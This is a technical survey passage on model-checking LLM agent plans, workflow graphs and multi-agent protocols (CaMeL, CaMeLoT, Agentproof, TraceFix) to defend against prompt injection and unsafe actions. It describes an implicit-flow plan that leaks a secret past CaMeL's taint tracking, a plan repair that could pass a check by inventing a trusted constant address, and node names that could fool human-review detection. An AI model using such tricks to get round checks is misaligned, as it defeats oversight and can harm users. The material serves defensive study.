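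In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 banking cases by what the attack needs. In 97, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so writing the plan first is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could contain calls the attack could use, so the defence depends on the policies. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 runs of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

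Garby and colleagues also describe a way to get secret data past CaMeL's tracking. It takes a plan of this form:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("m@evil.com", "rich!")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the interpreter assigns to it while running a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is above the threshold, the interpreter marks `tmp` but skips the assignment `rich = False`, so `rich` stays true and unmarked, and the email goes out. When the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out, so the recipient can tell whether the balance is above the threshold.

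A static analysis could catch this by marking everything that either branch might assign. CaMeLoT doesn't do such marking because it relies on CaMeL to control who may learn what.

### From Python to states

CaMeLoT first normalises the plan without changing its behaviour and parses it into a syntax tree. A program then divides the tree into regions of four types: tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops. If one tool call appears inside another's arguments, the inner call gets its region first. The program also looks up the names of each tool's arguments, so that a call with positional arguments, such as `send_direct_message(email, body)`, gives the same propositions as the same call with named arguments.

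Each region becomes a piece of the transition system. A tool call becomes one state. A conditional becomes a branching state, a state for each branch, and a state where the branches merge. A loop becomes an entry, a body and an exit. CaMeLoT discards all the conditions.

The labels record which tool the agent is calling, which tools it has already called, and how far the plan can trust each argument. CaMeLoT puts the possible origins of a value in order:

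trusted < user < untrusted < qllm

Constants in the plan are labeled "trusted", parameters of the user's query are "user", outputs of external tools are generally "untrusted", and anything from the quarantined model is "qllm". A value computed from several others takes the highest of their levels.

An argument gets the label "trusted" only at the lowest level and the label "tainted" only at the two highest. An argument at the level "user" gets neither label, so a recipient at that level would fail a rule that requires a trusted recipient but pass a rule that forbids a tainted one. Nikolaou and colleagues use both kinds of rule. They also write that values from the user are trusted, so this difference may be unintended.

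CaMeLoT then writes the model in the input language of nuXmv. *The NUXMV Symbolic Model Checker* (Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues) presents nuXmv as the successor to NuSMV, with added support for integers and real numbers. CaMeLoT needs only the finite part of the language. Its model has one variable for the current position in the plan and Boolean variables for the rest.

To keep the check small, CaMeLoT selects only the policies whose tools or propositions appear in the plan or in the configuration for that domain. Including the configuration matters for obligations such as "isolation must occur". A plan that never mentions isolation violates this rule, but a selection based on the plan alone would leave the rule out.

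In CaMeLoT, ordinary code does the whole translation, so the same plan always produces the same model. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) started from plans in plain English and had a language model write both the Kripke structure and the LTL formula. With GPT-5, this reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 96.3% on a simplified set of planning problems. A wrong verdict with this method can come from a mistranslation of one particular plan, whereas a mistranslation in CaMeLoT is a bug that somebody can find and fix for all plans.

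### A three-line plan that fails

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the method with this plan:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The second statement calls the quarantined model, and anyone who can post in the channel may be able to influence the address it returns. The rule is AG(call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted), which means the agent never sends a direct message to an address that came from an untrusted source.

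The plan has no branches, so the model has five states in a row: the start, one state for each statement, and the end. A hand-written version in nuXmv's language could look like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  pc : {start, read, extract, send, finished};
  email_tainted : boolean;
ASSIGN
  init(pc) := start;
  next(pc) := case
    pc = start   : read;
    pc = read    : extract;
    pc = extract : send;
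    TRUE         : finished;
  esac;
  init(email_tainted) := FALSE;
  next(email_tainted) := email_tainted | next(pc) = extract;
DEFINE
  call_send_direct_message := pc = send;
  recipient_trusted := !email_tainted;
CTLSPEC AG (call_send_direct_message -> recipient_trusted)
```

The variable `pc` holds the position in the plan. A plan with a loop would have a line such as `pc = loop : {body, after};`, where the braces let the checker follow either option. Once the quarantined model supplies the address, `email_tainted` becomes true and stays true.

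Only the state "send" has the call without a trusted recipient. Working backwards, the checker finds that "extract", "read" and "start" can all reach that state, so the rule is false at "start". The counterexample is the path start, read, extract, send.

The line `TRUE : finished` gives the last state an arrow to itself. FBK's *nuXmv 2.0.0 User Manual* (2019) defines AG and EG over infinite sequences of steps, and warns that one of nuXmv's methods ignores paths that end in a state without a successor. nuXmv rejected several plans without loops in the experiments, so CaMeLoT's generated models must have some equivalent of this arrow. Without one, a plan with no loops would have no infinite path and would satisfy every "on all paths" formula.

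### Repairing the plan

When a formula fails, CaMeLoT sends the privileged model a repair prompt containing the violated rule, a simplified description of the path and general instructions.

Cavada and colleagues describe procedures in nuXmv for discarding spurious counterexamples. These procedures can't discard a path that the plan's own conditions rule out, because CaMeLoT drops those conditions before nuXmv receives the model.

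The language model can also make a plan pass without making it safe. In the message example, the model doesn't have Bob's address because it hasn't read the channel. A good repair would get the address from a trusted source or ask the user. But the model could also make up an address and write it into the plan as a constant. CaMeLoT treats constants as trusted, so the new plan would satisfy the rule and might send the message to a stranger. Similarly, adding one line that requests approval satisfies the approval rule, whatever the answer.

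Nikolaou and colleagues give no figures on how often repair succeeds or what the repaired plans look like. They turned repair off in their first experiment, except that they allowed one repair prompt when a plan used an operation that CaMeLoT doesn't support.

### Agreement with CaMeL on 97 tasks

The first experiment measured how much of CaMeL's behaviour a pre-run check can reproduce. Nikolaou and colleagues rewrote CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo as CTL formulas. For example, the password policy became AG(call_update_password → password_trusted).

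They fully covered 22 of the 28 policies on where arguments may come from, including all those for banking and travel. The other six depend on facts that nobody can know before the run. Coverage was lower for restrictions on who may read a value, at 16 of 28.

The formulas also depend on which tool outputs are trusted. CaMeLoT's trust labels fully match CaMeL's for 24 of the 46 functions that only return data and partially match them for the other 22.

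Both systems then worked on all 97 tasks, without any injected attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote the plans. A system "passes" a task if it permits a plan that does what the user wanted, "fails" if it permits a plan that doesn't, and "blocks" if it rejects the plan.

| Outcome | Slack | Banking | Travel | Workspace | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 6 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 42 |
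| Both fail | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 22 |
| Both block | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Only CaMeLoT passes | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Only CaMeL passes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Nikolaou and colleagues set aside the 22 tasks that failed under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the remaining 75, or 79%. Each system passed about two thirds of these 75 tasks, so two unrelated systems with the same pass rates would agree on about 42 of them by chance.

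They attribute most of the 16 disagreements to CaMeL blocking calls because of facts known only at run time, such as who can read a file. This could explain the nine tasks that only CaMeLoT passed, but not the seven that only CaMeL passed. Six of those seven are in the Workspace suite, where CaMeLoT's trust labels fully match CaMeL's for only one of 14 functions. The outputs of the other 13 can be trustworthy or not, depending on the run, and CaMeLoT marks such outputs as tainted, so it probably blocked some harmless plans. The table can't confirm this because its last two rows don't distinguish plans that the other system blocked from plans that it permitted but that failed.

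CaMeLoT is meant to run in front of CaMeL, so a plan must pass both. Going by these results, the combination would complete 42 of the 97 tasks without repair, compared with 49 for CaMeL alone. The tests included no attacks, so every block stopped an agent that was trying to do what its user had asked. Some of these blocks follow directly from the policies. For example, when the task is to pay a bill from a text file, the recipient and amount come from the file, and one of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids payments with a tainted recipient or amount.

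CaMeL completed 6 of the 16 banking tasks here (37.5%). Garby and colleagues found the same rate in their test with two other models, where it completed 18 of 48 runs.

### Seven rules for a security agent

For the second experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules about the order and completion of steps, which CaMeL's policies can't naturally express. The agent acts as a junior analyst in a security operations centre. In the safe plan, it retrieves an alert, checks the sender's reputation, scans the attachments, confirms the affected host, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the host and resolves the incident. For each rule, they also wrote a variant of this plan that breaks that rule.

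| Rule | Formula | What the unsafe plan does |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A[¬isolate U confirmed] | isolates the host before confirming it |
| S2 | AG((isolate ∨ block_ip ∨ disable_account) → approval_requested) | isolates without requesting approval |
| S3 | AF isolate | never isolates the host |
| S4 | AG(create_ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) | leaves the ticket open |
| S5 | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) | isolates immediately after the scan |
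| S6 | AG((isolate ∨ escalate ∨ request_approval) → ticket_created) | takes a strong action before opening a ticket |
| S7 | AG(block_ip → ¬ip_tainted) | blocks an IP address taken from a language model's output |

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans. The comparison system, a simplified version of CaMeL that tracks only taint, caught only the violation of S7.

The score of seven to one is evidence that the translation works for several kinds of formula on short plans without loops or branches, but it doesn't measure how much safer CaMeLoT makes an agent. Nikolaou and colleagues say they designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express and expected CaMeL to miss most of the violations. They also wrote each unsafe plan to violate a particular formula, so nuXmv was bound to reject it if the translation was correct.

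They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write plans from prompts meant to produce mistakes. In one prompt, the user says a colleague has already raised suspicions by phone and time is short, "so skip the approval". Of four such plans, one violated both S1 and S2, and the other three violated S3, S4 and S6 respectively. CaMeLoT caught all four and the comparison system caught none. Each test also had a careful version of the prompt, but the paper doesn't report verdicts on the resulting plans, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

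At least one of the rules would cause false alarms in practice. S3 requires isolation on every path, but the agent's job includes closing false alerts. A plan that isolates the host only if the evidence points to a compromise would violate S3, and CaMeLoT would ask the language model to rewrite it.

### Does the model cover every real run?

Nikolaou and colleagues write that their treatment of loops "preserves potential policy violations across loop executions", but they give no proof. If this holds for the whole translation, a plan that passes the check for a universal formula also satisfies that formula when it runs. The claim is plausible for the order of calls in loops and branches, because the model allows every outcome of each condition, including the one that occurs in the real run. It is less certain for other parts of the translation.

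**Taint that travels round a loop.** Consider this plan:

```
recipient = "Bob"
for message in messages:
    send_direct_message(recipient, "Meeting at 3pm")
    recipient = query_ai_assistant(f"Who is next? {message}", str)
```

The recipient is trusted in the first round and tainted in every later one. A checker that updates the taint label on each transition will find the violation in the second round. If the translator instead fixes each argument's label in a single top-to-bottom pass, it will account for only the trusted constant. The paper describes both tagging variables while reading the syntax tree and updating labels on transitions, so it is unclear whether its method would catch this violation.

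**Exceptions.** None of the four types of region represents an error. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that Python's exception-based control flow makes static analysis difficult, and recommend replacing CaMeL's Python with a simpler language. If the call to isolate the host raises an error and the plan stops, the ticket stays open and the run violates S4, even though the plan passed. S1 and S3 can fail in the same way, because they also require something to happen. Stopping early can't violate the other four rules.

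According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's interpreter runs inside a retry loop written in ordinary Python. CaMeLoT's model ends with the plan, so it doesn't cover what the retry loop does afterwards. If a rule allows only one payment per task, and the first plan makes the payment and then crashes, a second plan that also pays once would pass a fresh check, but the user would have paid twice. Nikolaou and colleagues don't describe carrying the history bits over to the second check.

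**The meaning of "next".** S5 forbids isolation in the state immediately after the scan. Since assignments have their own regions, a line such as `x = 1` between the two calls probably adds a state between them. The plan would then satisfy S5, even though isolation would still be the agent's next call after the scan. A language model repairing a plan could add such a line by accident.

**Loops and obligations.** Without a fairness constraint, AF(done) fails for every plan that can enter a loop, and S4 can fail for the same reason. If the agent opens a ticket, loops through a list of attachments and then resolves the incident, S4 fails because of the path that never leaves the loop.

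This mistake makes the check too strict rather than unsafe, and it looks easy to fix. In the syntax from NuSMV's *FAIRNESS declarations*, the line `FAIRNESS pc = finished` would restrict the check to runs that finish. AF(done) would then pass automatically and no longer test anything, but S4 would correctly test whether every finished run closes its ticket. Assuming that runs finish is reasonable for these plans because CaMeL excludes arbitrary `while` loops and CaMeLoT doesn't support changing a list in place, so a loop through a list ends as long as every call in it returns.

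Two of the templates that CaMeLoT fills in from the user's prompt use EF, the operator for what is possible. For a request to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious, it produces AG(call_get_most_recent_transactions → EF(call_update_password)). A plan that puts the password change under a condition that can never be true would pass, because CaMeLoT drops the condition. As with any over-approximation, a "true" result for EF doesn't prove that the real plan can reach the state in question.

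Garby and colleagues defined a small programming language for agents and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that its interpreter prevents secret or untrusted data from influencing results that it shouldn't, even if the agent writes and runs new code. The theorem applies to the program that actually calls the language model. It covers the flow of data but not the order of calls. It also doesn't rule out leaks through whether a run finishes, and a plan can deliberately lift the restriction on untrusted data. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks. In both exceptions, the user told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

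### Checking time, and plans that have to change

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that checking a plan of realistic size takes far less computation than running it, and that rejecting a plan early saves tokens. They report neither checking times nor token counts. The claim about computation is very plausible for plans like theirs. The safe security plan has eight calls and no branches, so the checker has only one path to follow.

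The state explosion problem returns when plans have many branches. Dantas and colleagues warn that checking plans exhaustively becomes intractable as the plans grow longer and involve more propositions.

AgentDojo can't show how the method scales, because its tasks take only about 3.5 steps on average. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure and also finds that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. It introduces 60 new tasks that all require this, such as shopping tasks in which a website prompts the agent to log in first.

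CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four language models. Without a defence, three of the models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks and the weakest completed 10%. A better language model would probably not help much, because CaMeL fixes its program at the start and Li and colleagues chose tasks that defeat a fixed plan. CaMeLoT depends on the same kind of program.

The DRIFT defence also starts with a plan but can approve changes to it during the run. It completed 30% to 37% of the tasks with the three stronger models. A model checker for such an agent would have to check either each change as it happens or a model of everything the orchestrator might permit.

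## Checks of workflow graphs and agent protocols

In many agent systems, a developer defines the workflow graph in advance, and the language model only makes choices within it. A checker can therefore examine the graph once, before deployment, instead of examining a new plan for every request. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts such graphs from the code of four agent frameworks and checks them.

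### Extracting the graph

Developers define workflows differently in each of the four frameworks. A LangGraph developer adds nodes and edges one by one and lists the possible targets of each conditional edge. CrewAI takes a list of tasks and a setting for whether they run in sequence or under a manager. AutoGen organises agents as a group chat, where the speaking order defines the graph. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the developer nests agents inside sequential, parallel and loop agents.

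Agentproof has four extractors, one per framework, which all produce the same kind of graph. The graph has a finite set V of nodes, a set E of edges, one entry node and a set of exit nodes. Each node has a kind (entry, exit, tool, LLM, router, human, subgraph or passthrough), and so does each edge (direct, conditional, parallel or loop). Tool nodes also carry the names of the tools they call. The graph is therefore a transition system with node kinds and tool names as labels.

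nuXmv could check the same graphs, but someone would have to write the model by hand. For an email workflow with eight nodes, a hand-written model for Spin, another model checker, took about 60 lines. Xavier and colleagues say that their graph algorithms are standard. Their contribution is mainly the automatic extraction.

### The structural checks

Agentproof makes six checks that depend only on the graph and its labels. Five of them have a close CTL counterpart:

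| Check | Condition | CTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reachability | a path leads from the entry to each exit node e | EF at_e, for every e |
| Reverse reachability | every reachable node can reach an exit | AG EF exit |
| Dead ends | every node except an exit has an outgoing edge | AG ¬stuck |
| Human step | the graph contains a human node | EF human |
| Tool declaration | every tool node names at least one tool | AG(tool → declared) |
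| Router shape | every edge out of a router is conditional | none, because CTL labels states, not edges |

Here, a node is "stuck" if it has no outgoing edge and isn't an exit. In the CTL model, stuck nodes and exits each need a self-loop.

The CTL formulas cover only reachable nodes, while Agentproof's checks for dead ends, human steps and tool declarations cover all nodes. A workflow whose only human review step is unreachable therefore passes the human-step check, even though EF human is false.

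AG EF exit catches the most problems. It fails if the workflow can reach a dead end or a loop with no way out, such as the one in a test workflow where agents take turns brainstorming forever. Agentproof computes EF exit by searching backwards from the exits, as the labelling algorithm does. A loop with an exit edge passes, even though the agent might never take that edge.

Because the search ignores the conditions on edges, a pass doesn't prove that the real agent can always finish.

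### A human step somewhere, or on every path

Suppose a support agent sends ordinary refunds to a manager for review but pays urgent ones straight away. The graph contains a human node, so it passes the human-step check. Agentproof has an optional check that catches the urgent branch. The developer lists the sensitive tools, and every path from the entry to one of them must pass through a human node:

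¬E[¬human U sensitive]

Agentproof checks whether every path from the entry to a sensitive tool passes through a human node. It deletes the human nodes and searches forward from the entry. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, the path it took is the counterexample.

The formula guarantees only one human step before the first sensitive call. If the manager reviews one refund and the agent then loops through nine more, the formula is still true. Requiring a separate review for each refund takes a second formula:

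AG(sensitive → ¬EX E[¬human U sensitive])

This means the agent can't reach another sensitive call after the first without a human step in between. Neither formula records what the manager decided, and the approval rule for isolating a computer doesn't either.

### Temporal policies as automata

For other rules about order, Agentproof has a policy language with seven forms. The policy `G !tool:drop_table` forbids any call to `drop_table`. The policy `tool:fetch_pii -> F[<=3] tool:anonymize` requires the agent to anonymise personal data within three steps of fetching it. Agentproof translates each policy into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads events one at a time and enters a "violated" state when they break the policy.

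The automaton for `tool:draft_email -> F tool:human_review` has three states. A draft moves it from "idle" to "waiting", and a review moves it back. A second draft before a review moves it to "violated".

To check a graph, Agentproof pairs its nodes with automaton states and searches these pairs, starting at the entry node with the automaton idle. Suppose a router can send a drafted email to review or back for another draft. The search then finds the path (draft, waiting), (router, waiting), (draft, violated), which is a counterexample. The automaton's state has the same role as the history bits in a CTL model. The number of pairs is at most the number of nodes times the number of automaton states, |V| × |Q|, and the largest search in the tests visited 24 pairs.

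The automaton for the draft policy tests only that the agent never drafts twice without a review in between. This is the refund formula with different labels, AG(draft → ¬EX E[¬review U draft]), and it is weaker than AG(draft → AF review), which the policy appears to express. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it unreviewed and exits therefore passes, with the automaton still in "waiting". The sample policy for deployments, `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`, oddly places the approval after the deployment.

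Xavier and colleagues argue that if the search finds no violation, no run can violate the policy, because every run is a path through the graph. That is true of workflows that do one thing at a time, provided the extracted graph is complete, but not of workflows with parallel branches. Suppose two branches each draft an email and then have it reviewed. Any single path contains one draft followed by one review, so the search finds no violation. But in a real run, both drafts can come before either review, and the same automaton would report a violation on that run.

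### The 18 workflows and the extraction test

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows, six for LangGraph and four for each of the other frameworks, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five (27%) had structural defects. Two had dead ends, one had an exit the agent could never reach, one had wrongly marked router edges, and one had a tool node without tools. In one email workflow, the developer had forgotten to connect the drafting step to the sending step, so ordinary emails stopped at the drafting step.

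Ten of the 18 workflows (55%) had no human step and so violated a policy that requires one. This figure comes from the weaker check, which only tests whether a workflow contains a human node. In the other eight, an agent might still be able to reach a sensitive tool without passing through that node. Some of the ten may not need a human step, because their tasks carry little risk.

None of these percentages estimates how common such defects are in deployed systems. Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows and deliberately included known mistakes, so the 27% reflects how many flawed examples they chose to write. They acknowledge this and plan to study workflows from public repositories. They also wrote the 15 test policies, so the fact that all 15 fit the policy language is only weak evidence that it can express the policies others would need.

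The structural checks are fast enough. On synthetic graphs, they took 4 milliseconds for 1,000 nodes and 105 milliseconds for 5,000, far more nodes than any workflow in the collection has.

The extraction matters more, because a check on the wrong graph is worthless. On 27 test cases, the extractors found every node and edge and added no false ones. But the test cases were short stubs written to exercise known patterns of each framework, so they don't test how well the extractors handle the variety of real code.

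The test also exposed a weakness in Agentproof, which recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the node's name. It counts a step called `manager_approval` as a language-model step, which causes a false alarm. More seriously, it could count a language-model step called `human_readable_summary` as human review and pass a workflow without any oversight.

This matters more because Xavier and colleagues want the tool to stop attackers who can edit workflow files, and those attackers can choose the names. They haven't tested the tool against such an attacker. They plan to have it look instead for the markers LangGraph uses to pause a run for input, which would be harder to get wrong by accident.

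### Graphs that change during a run

Some frameworks let a program add agents or change the transition rules while the workflow is running. The result of checking the old graph then no longer applies. Xavier and colleagues list this as a threat that their pre-deployment check doesn't cover, and suggest either forbidding such changes or checking the graph again after each one.

If the workflow changes during a run, the second check must start at the current node and keep the run's history, as with a replaced plan. Suppose an agent has already passed its router when the program adds a human review before the router and a payment tool after it. A check from the entry succeeds because every path from there to the payment passes through the review, but the current run never went through the review and can still reach the payment without it.

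### Soundness of business workflows

Researchers in business process management have checked workflows for such defects since the 1990s, and their models handle parallel branches better. They use Petri nets, in which tokens mark the current position. A fork puts a token on each branch, and a join waits until every branch has delivered one. Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, call a workflow sound if it meets three conditions:

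- It can always still reach the state with a single token at the end and none elsewhere.
- Whenever a token reaches the end, no other tokens are left.
- Every task can happen in some run.

Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt (2022), in *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets*, note that the option to complete is roughly AG EF final in CTL. Agentproof's AG EF exit has the same form, but it is checked over single nodes, while AG EF final is checked over arrangements of tokens in a Petri net. Suppose a router chooses one of two branches and the next step waits for both. In Agentproof's graph, a path leads from every node to the exit, so the workflow passes. In the Petri net, the second token never arrives, so the join never fires. Van der Aalst and colleagues report that many errors in a set of 604 process models from the software company SAP came from mismatched splits and joins.

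The extra precision can require a lot of computation. Blondin and colleagues proved that deciding soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Adding features such as cancellation generally makes soundness undecidable. In practice, the check is often quick. Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2011), in *Analysis on demand*, checked 735 industrial models in a few milliseconds each.

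Unlike the agent literature, this field also has error rates for models that the researchers didn't write themselves. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study that found errors in at least 10% of more than 2,000 models, and in 20.9% of the SAP models.

### Thirty properties for a host agent

Agentproof requires a predefined workflow. In other systems, an agent splits each request into sub-tasks and hands them to tools or other agents. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) proposes two general models for such systems. The models draw on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to delegate work to each other.

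The host-agent model describes the agent that interacts with the user. This agent works out what the user wants and looks up suitable tools and agents in a registry. A language model then arranges the sub-tasks in a graph without cycles, where an edge means one sub-task must wait for another. An orchestrator sends out the sub-tasks, collects the results and combines them into a response.

The task-lifecycle model follows a single sub-task. It starts in CREATED, may wait in AWAITING DEPENDENCY, and then passes through READY, DISPATCHING and IN PROGRESS to COMPLETED. After a failure, the host can retry the sub-task or choose a fallback. The sub-task ends in ERROR if these options run out, or in CANCELED if it is called off.

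Allegrini and colleagues list 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle. Three of them are:

- **Every request eventually gets a response:** AG(Req_U → AF Resp_H)
- **The host calls an external service only if the service has passed validation:** AG(CL.invoke(EE, prot, payload) → VM(EE))
- **Every sub-task eventually ends:** AG(state = CREATED → AF(state ∈ {COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED}))

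Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly, so checking the validation formula does not test how good the validation is. The formula about sub-tasks is false if the model allows unlimited retries.

**Quantifying over sub-tasks.** Four of the host-agent properties contain "for every sub-task". One of them requires that the host invoke a sub-task only after all the sub-tasks it depends on are complete:

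AG(∀i ∈ D: CL.invoke(EE, prot, sub_task_i) → ∀p ∈ parents(sub_task_i): Completed(p))

CTL has no "for every i", so this becomes a CTL formula only once the sub-tasks are known. Allegrini and colleagues use the example of a financial planner that gathers market data, calculates the risk and then invests. If those are the only three sub-tasks, and each depends on the one before, the property is

AG(invoke_risk → completed_data) ∧ AG(invoke_invest → completed_risk).

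The next request will have a different graph and need different formulas. One can instead fix a maximum number of sub-tasks and let the model start with any possible dependency graph. A symbolic checker can handle all 29,281 possible graphs for five sub-tasks together, but a pass for five doesn't by itself prove that the formulas hold for six.

**Assumptions about outside services.** The property AG(MCP_Call → AF MCP_Response) says that every tool call eventually gets a response, and a matching property covers calls to other agents. The host doesn't control whether a tool's server answers, so the formula is false if the model includes a path where the server never responds, and true by the modeller's assumption if it doesn't. Allegrini and colleagues call this an assumption, and they count a timeout as a way for a call to end. If the orchestrator has a timeout and the timeout counts as a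 response, the formula becomes a checkable claim about the orchestrator's own code.

A first run of the model checker would expose a mismatch in one property. It is worded as "always possible" to reach a state where the host replies, but its formula, EF Resp_H, requires only one possible path from the start to such a state. AG EF Resp_H would express "always".

Another formula allows a sub-task to be in COMPLETED only if its previous state was IN PROGRESS. A finished run repeats its last state forever, so after one repeat the sub-task's previous state is COMPLETED and the formula is false. The model would instead have to store the last state that differed from the current one.

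Some of the properties also conflict with each other. Suppose the market-data service fails permanently and the data sub-task ends in ERROR, where it must remain. The host must then never invoke the risk sub-task, which depends on the data sub-task. But another property requires the host to invoke every sub-task in the graph eventually. A further property lets the host respond only after it has invoked them all, so unless the host replaces the graph, the user never gets a response, not even an error message. If a model allows a sub-task that another depends on to fail permanently, it can't satisfy all 30 properties.

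A model checker would find this conflict quickly, but Allegrini and colleagues do not report running one. Their case study matches properties to parts of the architecture and explains which attacks each property should prevent. Although its title includes "verification", it contains no executable model and no verdicts on whether the properties hold. They leave deriving models from code and checking those models to future work.

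### Repairing protocols with counterexamples

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a model checker to agents that work at the same time. Such agents can block each other. For example, a developer agent may hold the code repository and wait for the build server, while a testing agent holds the build server and waits for the repository. This deadlock depends on timing, so it may never appear in tests.

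TraceFix starts with a plain-language description of the task. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, first writes the topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels they can use to send messages. It then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles pseudocode. A translator turns the result into TLA+, Lamport's specification language, and the model checker TLC explores every order in which the agents can act and every choice they can make. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to revise the steps.

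TLC checks mainly four properties:

- **No deadlock:** some agent can always move until all have finished.
- **Mutual exclusion:** two agents never hold the same lock.
- **No orphan locks:** when all agents have finished, none holds a lock.
- **Drained channels:** when all agents have finished, no messages are left.

The last two resemble the requirement in business workflows that nothing be left over at the end. TraceFix has no counterpart to the option to complete, so agents that send each other messages forever without progress can pass. Xia and colleagues left out liveness because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft any number of times. That is a good reason not to require AF done, but AG EF done would allow the reviewer's loop and still catch loops with no way out. TLA+ can't express AG EF done because it is a linear-time logic.

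Xia and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 48 tasks themselves. In one of the hardest, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor produce a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had answered one request from each researcher and stopped. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision, and that researcher sent the analyst a new request that nobody would read. The researcher waited for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps answering requests until every researcher reports being done. After a second repair, to the reviewer, TLC found no violation in 7.7 million states.

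Thirty of the 48 protocols (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. All 48 passed after at most four repairs, and each final check took less than a minute. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 addressed deadlocks, 5 timeouts, 3 syntax errors and 1 leftover messages. All nine protocols that used only locks passed on the first attempt, so the difficulty came from the messages.

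Seven of the 20 deadlocks seem to come more from the notation than from the plan. The PlusCal agent committed to waiting for one message before checking which had arrived, whereas a real agent might have read whichever came first.

The verdicts apply to bounded models, in which a channel holds at most three messages by default. TLC reports any run that exceeds this limit as a violation instead of silently ignoring it. Repairs after a timeout are more worrying, because some simplify the retries until the check is fast enough. The verdict is then correct for the simplified protocol, which may lack behaviour that the task needs. One hard task timed out after five minutes when Xia and colleagues rechecked it with the default limit, so its original pass probably relied on a lower limit or simpler retries.

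### Running the verified protocols

At run time, each agent's prompt includes its verified steps. A monitor rejects messages and lock requests that the topology doesn't allow, but it doesn't enforce the order of the steps. An agent can therefore behave in ways the model doesn't include. This means the model is not an over-approximation of the running system, so the preservation theorem doesn't apply.

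Xia and colleagues measured what happens in practice with two small OpenAI models from 2025, in 3,456 simulated runs, some with injected tool failures. These are the results for the stronger of the two, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row:

| How the agents coordinated | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| verified steps in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
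| verified steps in the prompt, no topology monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a mediator carries out all lock and message operations | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| a shared chat room, no locks or channels | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The comparison with the chat room is weak evidence about the effect of model checking, because those agents also had no locks. Xia and colleagues isolated this effect better in a separate experiment on 15 tasks. For each task, they ran both a version of the protocol that TLC had rejected and one that it had passed, with the same monitor. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. This is good evidence that the repairs help, at least for agents of that strength and for tasks where the first draft was faulty.

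A reachable deadlock may not occur often. In one of the 15 tasks, the rejected protocol contained the circular wait between the developer and the testing agent, yet none of its nine runs deadlocked. But with two injected tool faults, it met only 71% of the objectives, while the repaired version met all of them.

To bring the agents' behavior closer to the model, Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor also track each agent's position in its protocol and reject out-of-order steps. The verdicts on mutual exclusion, orphan locks and leftover messages would then hold for the running system. This wouldn't be enough for deadlock, because a language model may fail to take a step that its protocol allows, leaving the other agents waiting as they would in a deadlock.

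## Evidence from recorded and monitored runs

Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position while it works, which is a form of runtime monitoring. A monitor is a program that checks an agent's calls one at a time against a rule. It can read a finished log, or it can sit between the agent and its tools and block calls. It doesn't require a model of everything the agent might do, but its verdict covers only the run it reads.

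### What one run can decide

Suppose an agent follows the seven-state workflow and produces the log s0, s1, s2, s3, s4. The workflow violates the approval rule AG(isolate → asked), but this log complies with it because the run didn't take the arrow from s1 to s5. A single log of s0, s1, s5 is enough to show that the workflow violates the rule.

If we turn a log into a transition system, every state has exactly one successor. "On all paths" and "on some path" then mean the same thing, so AF done and EF done always have the same truth value. AG EF done normally means that "done" stays reachable, but on a log whose last state repeats forever, it means only that the log ends in "done". A run that crashed in s3 would fail this check, even though the agent was one step from finishing.

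Researchers who study logs therefore mostly use LTL, often in a version for finite traces called LTLf. At position i of a trace whose last position is n:

- G f is true if f is true at every position from i to n.
- F f is true if f is true at some position from i to n.
- X f is true if i < n and f is true at position i + 1.
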